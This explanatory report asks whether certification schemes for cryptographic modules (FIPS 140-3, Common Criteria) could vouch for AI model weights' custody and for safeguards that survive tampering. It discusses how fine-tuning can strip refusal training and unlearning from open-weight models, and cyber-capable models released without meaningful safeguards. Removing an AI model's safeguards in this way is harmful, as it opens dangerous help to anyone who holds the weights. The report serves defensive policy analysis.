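# Could certification of tamper resistance work for AI model weights and safeguards?

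## What would a certificate of tamper resistance for an AI model claim?

A certificate of tamper resistance is a formal statement that a product withstands a described kind of attack, signed by a body that did not make the product. Governments have long relied on such certificates when buying cryptographic modules, which are chips, boxes or pieces of software that perform encryption and protect the secret keys it depends on. A similar certificate for an AI model could cover the model's safeguards, the measures that stop it from giving dangerous help, which someone with a copy of the model may try to remove. Or it could cover the copy itself, which a thief may try to steal.

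In October 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced a safeguard for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a new model it planned to let anyone download. The safeguard was meant to keep working after release, and it consisted of removing cyber-related data from the model's training, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). Moonshot said it wanted to avoid publishing a model that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The safeguard had to be in the model itself, because people who download a model run it on their own machines, where a filter on Moonshot's servers would have no effect. Moonshot had not set out to teach hacking, as Maier (2026) recounts in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The model's ability to exploit software flaws rose as its training grew, and the company traced the rise to security material in the general training data and security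 exercises among the practice tasks, then removed both.

### Weights, fine-tuning and safeguards

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers called weights, or parameters. Training sets their values. A program measures how far the model's output falls short, adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the output, and repeats this a great many times. Kimi K3, the model that K3.1 Pro builds on, has 2.8 trillion weights. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model.

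They can also fine-tune it, which means training the finished model further on new data, usually far less than the original training used. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights. Most fine-tuning has a harmless purpose, such as teaching a model to draft contracts in a law firm's house style, but the same procedure with different data can teach a model to answer requests it used to refuse.

Some safeguards are outside the model, such as a filter that checks each request and answer and blocks the dangerous ones. Others are in the model's weights. A developer can train the model to refuse, try to remove something it has already learned (called unlearning), or keep hazardous material out of the training data so that the model learns less about it.

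An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on servers it controls, and users send requests to those servers. Open weights are not quite open source. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), from an organisation that favours open models, covers sixteen notable open releases, and none came with the account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. This matters for certification because a laboratory that has only the downloaded weights cannot inspect what the developer left out of the training.

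Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer monitor how people use the model, and anyone running their own copy can trivially switch off an external filter (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*). The developer also cannot withdraw the model. OpenAI went back to the previous version of GPT-4o after outside testers found that an April 2025 update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not withdraw gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because that is an open-weight model, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

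After release, a model's only remaining protection is whatever its weights carry, and that is exposed to tampering. Tampering means changing a model's weights or internal activity, by fine-tuning or otherwise, so that its safeguards weaken. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) took it as established in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that a few steps of fine-tuning, each a round of small adjustments to the weights, could remove trained refusal and unlearning. People do this routinely. Casper and colleagues refer to thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards, and note that even fine-tuning on harmless data can bring out harmful behaviour.

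### How capable open-weight models are

How much tamper resistance matters depends on what a downloaded model can do, and in late 2026 the best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed models on sale. For each open model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored as high on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points, against 368 for the overall leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. An earlier Anthropic model had reached Kimi's score 93 days before that date, and 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. As Raschka notes, developers may have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models, so the gap to the true frontier is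 probably longer.

On some tasks, hardly any gap is left. Moonshot reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 58.2% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

The lag is longer in hacking, and estimates of it differ. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. The model performed like a closed model from February 2026 on narrow cyber tasks and like one from November 2025 on longer simulated attacks, which puts it four to seven months behind. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also matched GLM-5.2's cyber skills to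 a closed model from February 2026.

Z.ai has since released GLM-5.3. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranks it first among open-weight models on an index from the research group Epoch AI, at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. That lag is at the longer end of the British range, but it was measured differently, so it is hard to say whether the gap in hacking is still closing. Either way, open-weight models' hacking ability is rising. In tests by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once. This was the firm's strongest result so far from an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

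Safeguards have not kept up with these abilities. When British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, CAISI reported that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, describe GLM-5.3 as released without meaningful safeguards. They work for Anthropic, which sells closed models that compete with it, though the government finding on K3 is similar.

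How much harm follows is a separate question. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports the view of Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter *Interconnects*. He says that nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to the model by 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights, and that this weakens the case for banning open models. This is limited evidence, because the period is short and attackers rarely disclose their tools. Lambert's argument is also about bans, whereas a certificate would leave open release legal and give users and governments some information about the model they are getting.

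### The durability claim and the custody claim

The phrase "tamper-resistant model" can refer to two claims. The durability claim is that a model's safeguards resist removal by someone who already has the weights. The custody claim is that outsiders and unauthorised insiders cannot obtain the weights.

The custody claim and the durability claim can each be true without the other. Suppose a company keeps its weights on servers that no thief can reach, but the model's only safeguard is ordinary refusal training, which a few steps of fine-tuning would undo. The custody claim is true and the durability claim is false. Now suppose a developer trains a model without any material on dangerous pathogens, finds that even determined fine-tuning doesn't give it useful knowledge of them, and publishes the weights. The durability claim is true for that subject, but the developer can't make a custody claim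 because anyone can download the weights.

For an open-weight model, a certificate can only claim durability. For a closed model, custody comes first, and durability is a second line of defense if someone steals the weights. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a closed model through an online service, and Casper and colleagues note that several studies of tampering worked through such services. These customers alter the weights without ever holding them, so the custody claim can remain true even if the safeguards are gone.

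Neither claim can be absolute. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can only make removing them more laborious. A durability claim without a number is therefore either false or uninformative. An honest claim would be roughly that an attacker with no more than a stated amount of computing power, data and skill cannot raise the model's performance on specified hazardous tasks above a stated level. Makers of burglary safes similarly rate a door by how many minutes it withstands a stated set of tools. Tamirisa and colleagues sought this kind of result when they tried to build safeguards that would survive hundreds of steps of fine-tuning, where earlier ones had failed after a few.

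According to Maier, Moonshot's public justification for releasing K3.1 Pro rests instead on its rank among other models: it remains behind, in hacking ability, closed models that have been on the market for at least three months. On Raschka's index of general ability, the lag at release was only 64 days, so such a rule depends heavily on the choice of test. Moonshot's claim also describes the model only as shipped. Closed models keep improving, so the claim should hold by a wider margin over time if K3.1 Pro stays the same, but anyone with the weights can change the model.

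### What any certificate needs

A certificate must specify exactly what it covers. For durability, that would naturally be one particular file, which a laboratory can identify by its hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. But people who download open-weight models modify them and publish the results, and each modified copy is a new file with a different hash. The certificate would therefore describe one file while making a prediction about thousands of others. For custody, the certificate would mainly cover an organisation, including its servers, staff and suppliers, because the same weights may be safe in one data centre and exposed in another.

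The certificate must also state which attacker the product is supposed to withstand. An independent party has to run the test, and a second competent team must be able to repeat it with the same outcome. Moonshot compared a version of its model trained with the security data to one trained without it, which is more than most developers publish. But Moonshot ran this test itself on an internal benchmark, and Maier observes that outsiders cannot check the key comparison with closed models. Finally, an authority has to decide what counts as a pass, publicly endorse the result and be accountable if it is wrong.

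Evaluation is the examination of a product against a set of requirements. Certification is an authority's formal decision that the product meets them. Accreditation is a finding that a laboratory is competent to carry out evaluations. The US and Canadian scheme for cryptographic modules, known as CMVP, keeps the three separate. According to NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, independent laboratories test each module, a separate body called NVLAP accredits the laboratories, and CMVP reviews every laboratory's submission and issues the certificate (it calls this "validation"). Much AI evaluation happens without certification or accreditation. For example, CAISI, a government body, evaluated how capable GLM-5.2 is, but nobody certified the model.

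### The comparison with cryptographic modules

This scheme understandably attracts people who want assurance about AI models. Its standard, FIPS 140-3, has four levels, so a buyer can ask for more protection where more is at stake. Commercial laboratories do the testing, so the government doesn't have to employ all the testers. The results go on a public list. NIST counts over 1,000 modules with active certificates and over 5,000 since the programme began. A new certificate normally keeps a module on the active list for five years, but if CMVP revokes the certificate, federal agencies must stop using the module.

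Government purchasing rules also create demand for certificates. US federal agencies must treat data encrypted by an uncertified module as if it were plain text, so a manufacturer that wants to sell to them has to get the certificate. Under an equivalent rule for AI, a ministry would buy only from a list of models whose safeguards or custody a laboratory had tested.

The first difficulty is that the two products serve different purposes. A cryptographic module guards a short secret, and a typical strong key is 32 bytes long. The user sends in data, and the module encrypts or signs it and returns the result without releasing the key. Some modules erase the key when they detect that someone is drilling into the case. The weights of a model the size of Kimi K3 take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte per number, and in an open-weight release the developer hands over all of them. The weights have no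 case that could detect an attack and erase them. An attacker can make as many copies as they like and start again from a fresh one after each failed attempt, with nobody watching.

A safeguard in an open-weight model also differs in kind from a key, which is either secret or not. The safeguard is a tendency to refuse or a lack of some skill, not a secret, since the attacker can already read every number in the file. It can weaken by degrees, so a laboratory would have to decide how much weakening counts as failure.

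A closed model is a much better match. Its weights are a secret, though much larger than a key, and users can send requests and receive answers without access to them, just as they can with a key inside a module. The custody claim therefore resembles what a module's certificate already covers. The durability claim, by contrast, has to hold even after the attacker has obtained everything a module is designed to protect.

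## How are cryptographic modules certified?

Until the mid-1990s, each government office in the United States and Canada that wanted encryption products had to assess them itself. There were no standard requirements, so every office needed some expertise and manufacturers had to support repeated assessments. The two governments announced CMVP on 17 July 1995 so that one assessment could serve every office, according to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2025).

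### A module's route through FIPS 140-3

For example, a company might want a FIPS 140-3 certificate for a plug-in server card it makes. The card stores the secret keys that a tax office uses to sign its electronic letters.

The company first defines the module by drawing a boundary, which might enclose the whole card or only one chip and its firmware. The certificate will cover only what is inside the boundary, which excludes the server, the tax office's own software and the staff. A buyer who overlooks the boundary can easily assume that a certificate for one component covers the whole product. The company also writes a security policy, which in this scheme is a public description of the module's services and protections that buyers can compare with their own needs.

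The company then hires an accredited laboratory of its choice, which gives the laboratory a commercial interest in keeping its client. The laboratory works through a fixed list of requirements and tests, little of which is in FIPS 140-3 itself. NIST explains that the requirements come from the international standard ISO/IEC 19790 and the test methods from another, ISO/IEC 24759. Each item on the list consists of an assertion that must be true of the module, the evidence the company must supply, and the instructions the tester must follow. If the assertion is that the casing is opaque, for example, the company might supply drawings and a description of the material, and the tester would inspect the card to confirm them. The laboratory must answer each test instruction separately, without referring back to an answer it gave elsewhere.

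Testers also read the documentation and source code. A related programme checks that the algorithms produce the correct outputs for a set of test inputs. The card's source of randomness needs its own validation, because an attacker can guess keys that come from a predictable source.

If the testers find a fault, the company corrects the card or its documents and resubmits them. Laboratories face penalties for submitting nonconforming modules, so CMVP should receive only modules that the laboratory expects to pass. A company can give up without the public learning that it tried, because it chooses whether to appear on the list of modules under test. The public can therefore count the modules that passed but not the failed attempts.

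CMVP's reviewers work from the laboratory's report and supporting documents. They send comments to the laboratory, which consults the company and replies, and this repeats until the reviewers are satisfied. CMVP then publishes a certificate number, the exact version of the module and the configuration that the laboratory tested. Since June 2024, NIST has issued two-year interim certificates as well as the normal five-year ones to work through its queue.

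Even a fixed list of requirements needs interpreting, and outsiders cannot always see how that is done. Geomys' *Go FIPS 140-3* describes a module for the Go programming language whose next version could not be submitted because of NIST's comments on its source of randomness. The laboratory had apparently not asked for data that a new test procedure might require. The team preparing the module could find no public description of the procedure, so it relied on the laboratory's guidance.

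NIST publishes much of this interpretation as implementation guidance and keeps adding to it. The edition of 20 November 2026, announced in NIST's *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements* (2026), has two new items on random number generation alone. The standard changes far more slowly. NIST posted the first public draft of FIPS 140-3 in July 2007 and published the final version in March 2019.

### What Levels 1 to 4 add

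Each of the four levels adds requirements to the one below across 11 areas, such as physical security, user authentication and the handling of keys. The number of levels was a matter of judgement, and NIST proposed five in 2007 before going back to four in 2009 (*FIPS 140-3, Revised Draft Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules*). The levels are meant for data ranging from low-value administrative records to information that protects lives, and for settings ranging from a guarded building to a completely unprotected place.

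A Level 1 module must use approved algorithms and ordinary production-grade components, according to Intertek's *FIPS 140-3 is the de-facto standard to certify cryptography*. It needs no special physical protection. SecureW2's *FIPS 140-3 Explained* gives software libraries on general-purpose operating systems as a typical example. If the tax office's card had only a Level 1 certificate, the testers would not have checked what happens when a thief opens it.

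Level 2 adds tamper evidence. The card needs an opaque cover, and tampering must leave visible traces. These traces don't stop an intruder, and they help only if somebody looks at the card afterwards. The module must also distinguish between roles, so that an ordinary user cannot do what an administrator can.

Level 3 adds an active response to tampering. An overview by the testing laboratory atsec (2019) lists requirements for a strong enclosure or coating, protection from direct probing, and circuits that detect when someone opens a cover or door. The card then erases its keys, so the thief gets the hardware without them. The module must also identify the individual user, whereas Level 2 requires it to identify only the user's role. Abnormal temperatures and voltages can make a chip malfunction, so the company must either build in protection against them or show through testing that these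 conditions do not expose the keys.

At Level 4, tamper detection must surround the whole module, so that drilling through the side triggers the same response as opening a door. Protection against abnormal conditions becomes compulsory. The module must also defend against fault injection, in which an attacker causes hardware errors in the hope of extracting secret information.

The level matters when the attacker can reach the module, but a higher level doesn't make the cryptography stronger. The company could sell a Level 1 card and a Level 4 card that run the same approved algorithm with keys of the same length. Someone who intercepted an encrypted letter would face the same mathematical problem in both cases.

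Most of what Levels 3 and 4 add therefore depends on hardware that can detect an intruder. For pure software, atsec's overview lists operating-system access controls and audit records at Level 2. These are of little use if the attacker owns the computer, and an attacker can run an open-weight model on their own computer from the day it is released.

### Common Criteria starts from a threat

Common Criteria is an international scheme for evaluating the security of IT products, including smart cards and operating systems. Government bodies from 12 countries contributed to the 2022 edition. Its purpose is to permit "comparability between the results of independent security evaluations" (standard quoted in Persson, 2024, *Introduction to Common Criteria for developers, evaluators and certifiers*). FIPS 140-3 makes results comparable by holding every module at a given level to the same requirements,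 whereas Common Criteria lets the requirements vary but prescribes how to write and check them.

The product being examined is called the target of evaluation. For the tax office's card, that would be a particular version of the hardware and firmware, and its user manuals. As in FIPS, everything else is part of the surroundings.

A protection profile sets out what buyers need from a type of product, whoever makes it. For instance, a group of governments could write one for all signing cards. It would list the threats the cards must counter, the assumptions made about their surroundings, and the security functions they must have.

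The security target does the same job for one product. The company writes it and may declare in it that the card conforms to a protection profile. Evaluators check the reasoning as well as the product. In *Errata and Interpretation for CC:2022 (Release 1) and CEM:2022 (Release 1)* (2025), CCMB, the board that maintains the Common Criteria, sets out the test for add-on modules that extend a protection profile. If a product meets every requirement linked to a threat, the threat must be removed, sufficiently diminished or limited in its effects.

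A company can write a narrow security target that assumes the card will stay in a locked room, and receive a valid certificate for a card whose protections could be broken if it were left overnight in an open office. Buyers therefore have to read the target to interpret the certificate.

### What the assurance levels measure

The best-known part of a Common Criteria certificate is its Evaluation Assurance Level, or EAL, which runs from 1 to 7. The table draws on CCMB's *Common Criteria for Information Technology Security Evaluation, Part 5* (2022). AVA_VAN is the standard's code for the vulnerability analysis, in which evaluators look for ways to break the product. The last column gives the strongest class of attacker the product must withstand in that analysis.

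| Level | What the evaluation adds | AVA_VAN | Attacker resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Tests of the finished product, a review of its manuals and a search for publicly known flaws | 1 | Basic |
| EAL2 | Basic design documents and the developer's own test results | 2 | Basic |
| EAL3 | Fuller test coverage and controls on the development site | 2 | Basic |
| EAL4 | A more detailed design and the source code or its equivalent | 3 | Enhanced-Basic |
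| EAL5 | Design descriptions in a restricted, more precise notation | 4 | Moderate |
| EAL6 | A mathematical model of selected security rules | 5 | High |
| EAL7 | A mathematical specification and a complete independent repeat of the developer's tests | 5 | High |

Evaluators can complete an EAL1 evaluation without the developer's help and at little cost. CCMB considers EAL4 the highest level that is likely to be economical to add to an existing product line. A company normally has to design for the higher levels from the start. EAL7 is practical only for products with a narrow security function that is well suited to mathematical analysis.

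An EAL measures how deeply the evaluators examined the product, not how secure it is. The two are easy to confuse because evaluators usually assume a stronger attacker at higher EALs. But from EAL2 to EAL3, they see more of the development process and demand more complete tests while assuming the same attacker. The assumed attacker also stays the same from EAL6 to EAL7, although the examination is deeper.

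A company can also raise only one part of the examination, which the standard calls augmentation. The card could have an EAL4 evaluation with the vulnerability analysis of EAL6, provided the company justifies the addition. The card would then have to withstand much stronger attackers than an ordinary EAL4 product. But a company may not claim an EAL while omitting one of its parts.

### The vulnerability analysis

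In the vulnerability analysis, evaluators try to defeat the product's security functions, following CCMB's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022). At the lowest level of analysis, they look up publicly known weaknesses and test whether any apply. From the second level, they also use the design documents to identify possible weaknesses themselves. From the third, they must include conference papers and university theses in their reading. At the fourth and fifth, they must plan the search in advance and cover all the design evidence.

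CCMB requires evaluators to consider any possible attack, whatever the method. The one large exception is weaknesses in the cryptographic algorithms themselves, which are out of scope. The evaluators check that the card implements its algorithm correctly, but not whether the algorithm is strong. A high Common Criteria rating, like a high FIPS level, therefore doesn't measure the strength of the algorithm.

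A product's surroundings can also rule out an attack. CCMB gives the example of an attack that needs two weeks of undetected access to a product in a place with regular patrols. This weakness doesn't count against the product, because the patrols would catch the attacker first. If the owner moves the product to an unguarded site, the attack becomes possible and the certificate no longer describes the product's situation.

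Evaluators also limit their search for attacks. At the second step, they would not consider attacks that need a Moderate or stronger attacker, according to *Scheme Note 22 Vulnerability Assessment* from FMV, the Swedish defence agency that contributed to the standard. The certificate gives no information about resistance to such attacks.

### Scoring an attack

To decide whether an attack is within an attacker's reach, evaluators give it a score called its attack potential. They add up points for five things:

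- **Time** to find the weakness and exploit it, from 0 points for up to a day to 19 for more than six months.
- **Expertise**, from 0 for a layman to 6 for an expert and 8 for several experts in different fields.
- **Knowledge of the product**, from 0 for public information to 7 for sensitive information, which only particular teams at the developer share, and 11 for critical information known to a few individuals.
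- **Access to the product**, from 0 if it is unlimited to 4 if it is moderate (the attack needs less than a month of access and fewer than a hundred samples) and 10 if it is difficult.
- **Equipment**, from 0 for standard tools to 4 for specialised ones and 9 for several kinds of custom-built equipment.

These can partly replace one another. Better equipment may save time, for example, and evaluators should score the cheapest combination that works.

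Suppose an expert breaks the tax office's card in a month, using sensitive design information, moderate access to the card and specialised equipment. The first column of points in the table below gives the points for this attack. The second gives the points for the same attack if the design is public, and the third if the attacker also has unlimited access to the card.

| Factor | Sensitive design | Public design | Public design, unlimited access |
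|---|---|---|---|
| Time: one month | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Expertise: one expert | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Access | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Equipment: specialised | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **Total** | **25** | **18** | **14** |

CCMB sorts the totals into bands. A score of 0 to 9 means a Basic attacker could carry out the attack. The Enhanced-Basic band covers 10 to 13 points, Moderate 14 to 19 and High 20 to 24. An attack with 25 points or more is Beyond High.

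The attack on the card scores 25 points, just enough to rate it Beyond High. The card can therefore pass the vulnerability analysis at all five steps and receive a certificate at the highest one, even though the attack succeeded in the laboratory. The evaluators record the weakness as a residual vulnerability, which means that the assumed attackers cannot exploit it.

If the design is public, the total drops to 18, in the Moderate band. The card still passes the first three steps, enough for an ordinary EAL4, but it fails the fourth and fifth. The seven lost points came from keeping the design secret, so a leak could remove them after the certificate was issued, without any change to the card itself. Attacks can also become easier when someone writes and distributes a tool for them, since a less skilled person can then do the expert's work.

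The 14-point version is the closest to an open-weight model, because downloading the model gives an attacker unlimited access and much of the relevant knowledge. The score therefore has to come almost entirely from time, skill and equipment. Computing power would presumably count as equipment, because CCMB's examples of specialised equipment include hundreds of PCs linked across the internet. That example shows the scale's age, and a version for AI would need its own values for rented computing power.

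### How firm the numbers are

CCMB states that the values are "not mathematically proven" and that evaluators may have to adjust them for different technologies. Small changes can decide the outcome. If the attack on the card took two weeks instead of a month, it would score 2 points for time and 23 in total. That would put it in the High band, and the card would fail at the fifth step.

One of CCMB's own examples shows how easily a score can be off by a point. Users log in with a number of four to six digits, none of which may repeat. In the worst case they choose four digits, which gives 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 possibilities. The system forbids 14 simple sequences, so 5,026 remain, and an attacker needs 2,513 guesses on average. The system allows 60 guesses an hour, so the attack takes about 42 hours. CCMB gives the attack a total of 1 point. By the published values, though, the time alone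 scores 1, and the "easy" access that CCMB assumes should add another. Both totals are far down in the lowest band, so the difference doesn't affect the rating here. But the result of the fifth step depends on whether the total is 24 points or 25.

Some industries have their own scales. Smart-card evaluators score the effort of finding an attack separately from the effort of carrying it out (GlobalPlatform, 2026), while the general method combines them. The score bands also differ, so readers need to know which scale a score comes from. On the smart-card scale, a score of 25 to 30 shows resistance to Moderate attackers, and a score of 31 or more shows resistance to High attackers.

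The tax office's card would come under separate guidance for devices with a protective casing. *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, adapts the general method to these devices based on past evaluations. An earlier version from JIL, under the same title, separates attacks on the enclosure from attacks on the circuit boards inside it and on the interior of the chips, which require very different tools. These scales rest on evaluators' experience with one kind of product, and someone would first need to build up such experience with AI models to make a scale for them.

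### A checklist or a rated attacker

Under FIPS 140-3, a laboratory checks that the module has every feature its level requires. In Common Criteria's vulnerability analysis, evaluators try to break the product and score how hard it was, which gives assurance against an attacker of a rated strength. However, at FIPS Levels 3 and 4, laboratories also test defences against attackers who measure a module from outside, for instance by tracking its power consumption, but only for attacks that the standard specifies.

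Common Criteria has also moved some way towards the checklist. The guide to its 2022 edition (ISO/IEC, 2022) distinguishes attack-based from specification-based evaluation. The new edition formally includes "exact conformance", under which a product must match a protection profile and the evaluation may not go beyond it. A company that chooses exact conformance cannot augment an EAL. According to atsec (2023), new exact-conformance evaluations must use the 2022 edition from 1 January 2027.

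Two laboratories using the same checklist ought to reach the same result, and a manufacturer knows in advance what to build. But a module cannot fail because of an attack that the checklist's writers did not foresee. Evaluators who attack the product may find such an attack if they are skilled enough. CCMB accepts that evaluators find some weaknesses only through experience, in a way that another evaluator could not reproduce step by step, and it requires written records so that others can at least check the conclusions.

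Writing a checklist also requires knowing which features keep attackers out. A checklist for securing model weights might be possible, since it would include familiar measures such as access controls and secure hardware. But developers have no comparable list of training methods that reliably keep a safeguard in place once someone else has the weights. A certificate of safeguard durability would therefore have to rely mainly on attacking the model and rating the effort required.

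## How much security has certification delivered?

Certification is useful only if it makes products harder to break. Nobody has measured this effect directly for cryptographic modules. The indirect evidence includes counts of the flaws that laboratories caught, one large study of certified products after their release, and several well-documented failures.

### Flaws that testing caught

In 2002 Annabelle Lee, then director of CMVP, reported that 80 of 164 modules submitted for testing had security flaws. According to Route Fifty's *FIPS testing finds lots of mistakes in crypto IT*, these flaws involved physical security, random number generation or key handling. Laboratories had also found security flaws in 88 of 332 algorithm implementations. Almost every product had documentation errors.

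A 2011 NIST handout, *ITL's Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP)*, reported that 61% of modules had security flaws that the manufacturer corrected during testing. CMVP collected the figures from the testing laboratories every quarter.

These manufacturers had chosen to pay for a test and could read the requirements in advance. About half or more still submitted a flawed module, so their own checks had not been enough. The corrections also came before any government office relied on the certificate.

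The handout goes further and claims that, without CMVP, a federal agency buying a module would have got a sound one less than half the time. That follows only if the modules on sale without CMVP would have been as faulty as those companies submitted to it. They might have been better, because a company that expects a laboratory to check its work may do less checking itself and submit an unfinished version. They might also have been worse, since careless companies may never apply. To find out, someone would have to put comparable uncertified modules through the same tests, and nobody has published such a comparison.

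The figures also don't measure how serious the flaws were. Neither source defines a security flaw, so the counts may mix faults that expose keys with departures from the standard that no attacker could exploit. The rise from 49% to 61% is therefore poor evidence that modules got worse, especially since a new version of the standard came into use in between. The counts also leave out any flaws the laboratories missed.

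### Certified products after their release

In *sec-certs* (2023), Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues looked for flaws that became public in products with Common Criteria certificates. They collected 1,631 active and 3,725 archived certificates from the scheme's official website. Their software compared each product's name, maker and version with the product records in the US National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of known security flaws. Two of the researchers checked the matches for 100 certificates by hand and found that 89% of them were correct matches.

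The software linked 362 certificates to 3,114 vulnerabilities. That is about 7% of all certificates, but the true share is probably higher, because only 684 certificates matched any product record and the method can't find vulnerabilities in a product without one. Just over half of those 684 had a known vulnerability. This share is probably too high for certified products in general, because the database mostly adds product records when somebody reports a vulnerability.

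About 59% of the vulnerabilities became public after the product's certification date. The other 41% were already public by then. Makers may have fixed many of these in the certified version, but the matching could not show whether they had. At least one maker left three of these flaws unfixed until it issued an update three years after certification.

The researchers also asked whether products that were examined more deeply had fewer or less severe vulnerabilities while their certificates were valid. They used a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. A value of −1 would mean that deeper examination always went with fewer (or less severe) vulnerabilities, and 0 would mean no such relation.

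| Part of the evaluation | Correlation with number of vulnerabilities | Correlation with average severity |
|---|---|---|
| Overall EAL | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.28 |
| Tracking of the product's parts and versions | −0.07 | −0.35 |
| Vulnerability analysis (AVA_VAN) | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Test coverage | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.33 |
| Independent testing | −0.05 | −0.29 |

Products with a higher EAL therefore tended to have less severe vulnerabilities, but not clearly fewer of them. The correlation with severity, −0.28, accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the rankings, so Janovsky and colleagues overstate it when they call it strong. The near-zero correlations with the number of vulnerabilities are hard to interpret, because products without a database record were presumably counted as having none, which would hide part of any real relation.

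Even the link with severity doesn't establish that deeper evaluation made products safer, because careful companies may both write better software and apply for higher levels. The table gives some support to this explanation, since keeping good track of a product's parts and versions correlated with milder flaws about as strongly as the vulnerability analysis did. High levels are also most practical for small products with a narrow function, which have less that can go wrong.

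The study leaves out smartcards, the products closest to a tamper-resistant key store. Their makers seldom report flaws to the public database, and the researchers found only two distinct vulnerabilities across 23 smartcard certificates. Both were well known, and one was ROCA, a weakness in keys generated by Infineon chips. Most of the public evidence on hardware meant to withstand an attacker with physical possession therefore comes from individual cases.

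### EUCLEAK: a flaw that about 80 evaluations missed

The German manufacturer Infineon makes secure elements, which are small chips that store keys and use them to sign data. Passports and bank cards contain them, as does the YubiKey, a small device for logging in to websites. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) showed that Infineon's cryptographic library leaked information about a secret through the time one calculation took. An attacker with a few minutes of physical access, expensive equipment and considerable skill could recover a YubiKey's signing key and make a working copy of the device.

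The flaw had been there for 14 years, during which Infineon's chips and the faulty part of the library went through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the two highest levels of vulnerability analysis.

The evaluators had an advantage over Roche, who works for NinjaLab, a small French security company, because they could read the source code. He had to work out what the chip was doing from measurements, which took him two years with long breaks, and at one point he gave up. But the evaluators' method depends partly on published research. Roche quotes Aldaya, García and Brumley, who wrote in 2020 that specialists considered this type of calculation safe because nobody had published such an attack on it. An evaluator who followed the literature therefore had little reason to look for one.

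The 80 evaluations were also not independent attempts to find the flaw. Infineon obtained as many as seven successive certificates for the same chip. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) issued most of these certificates, and when it recertifies a product, the laboratory can reuse results from the previous evaluation. One laboratory, TÜV Informationstechnik, evaluated the repaired chip described below, its older version and another chip family from Roche's list, which BSI certified in *EUCC-3087-2026-04-0004* (2026). Janovsky and colleagues found that this pattern is typical. Laboratories keep their test procedures and results confidential, so a different laboratory cannot easily repeat or continue the work.

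Roche told Infineon, Yubico (which makes the YubiKey) and the French and German authorities about the flaw on 19 April 2024. Yubico was already replacing Infineon's library with its own and released the new version on 6 May. But users cannot update the software on a YubiKey, so keys already sold remained vulnerable. Infineon had a working fix by late July, and Roche published his findings on 3 September.

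On 2 October, BSI certified a repaired trusted platform module (TPM), a chip that protects keys inside a computer. In its public entry, BSI (2024) described the new software only as "including optimizations and bugfixes". Readers could not tell from this that the previous version had a serious flaw. BSI later confirmed to the German technology site heise online (*EUCLEAK*) that it had issued three new certificates for TPMs with the EUCLEAK repair. It was still reviewing other products that contained Infineon chips.

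In August 2025, BSI (2025) also recertified four versions of the older TPM software that are on Roche's list of affected products. Its report says that "recently acquired new knowledge" required a narrower certificate, but does not name EUCLEAK. The hardware and software were identical to what BSI had certified in 2023, but the new certificate covers only the function that installs an update. It is valid until July 2028. Its headline rating is the same as the repaired chip's, EAL4 with the fourth step of the vulnerability analysis, so a buyer who looked only at the rating would think the two versions equally secure.

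Testing still helped with the repair. Infineon offered to send Roche a repaired TPM, but he declined because he could hardly confirm the fix without the source code. He left the check to the evaluation laboratory, which had the code.

Roche also advises people to keep using the affected devices. A vulnerable YubiKey is much better than none. Its main purpose is to defeat phishing, in which criminals trick people into entering their passwords on a fake website, and EUCLEAK doesn't make phishing easier. To use EUCLEAK, an attacker has to get hold of the device, open its case and, to keep the owner from noticing, put it back together.

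Testing can be worthwhile even if it misses a flaw, because its purpose is to make successful attacks rarer and more expensive. One expensive attack after 14 years is consistent with that purpose, but it is weak evidence that testing achieved it. Evaluators may have removed many other flaws from these chips, but their detailed reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot count those flaws. Few people outside the laboratories also had the equipment and patience to look for flaws themselves.

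Certification has left a public record that helps people find other affected products once someone discovers a flaw. In an earlier attack on chips made by NXP, researchers spent half a day to a day searching certification documents for similar products. Janovsky and colleagues repeated the search in 15 minutes with their own software and found 15 more certificates that referred to the vulnerable library. Uncertified products have no comparable record of which components they contain.

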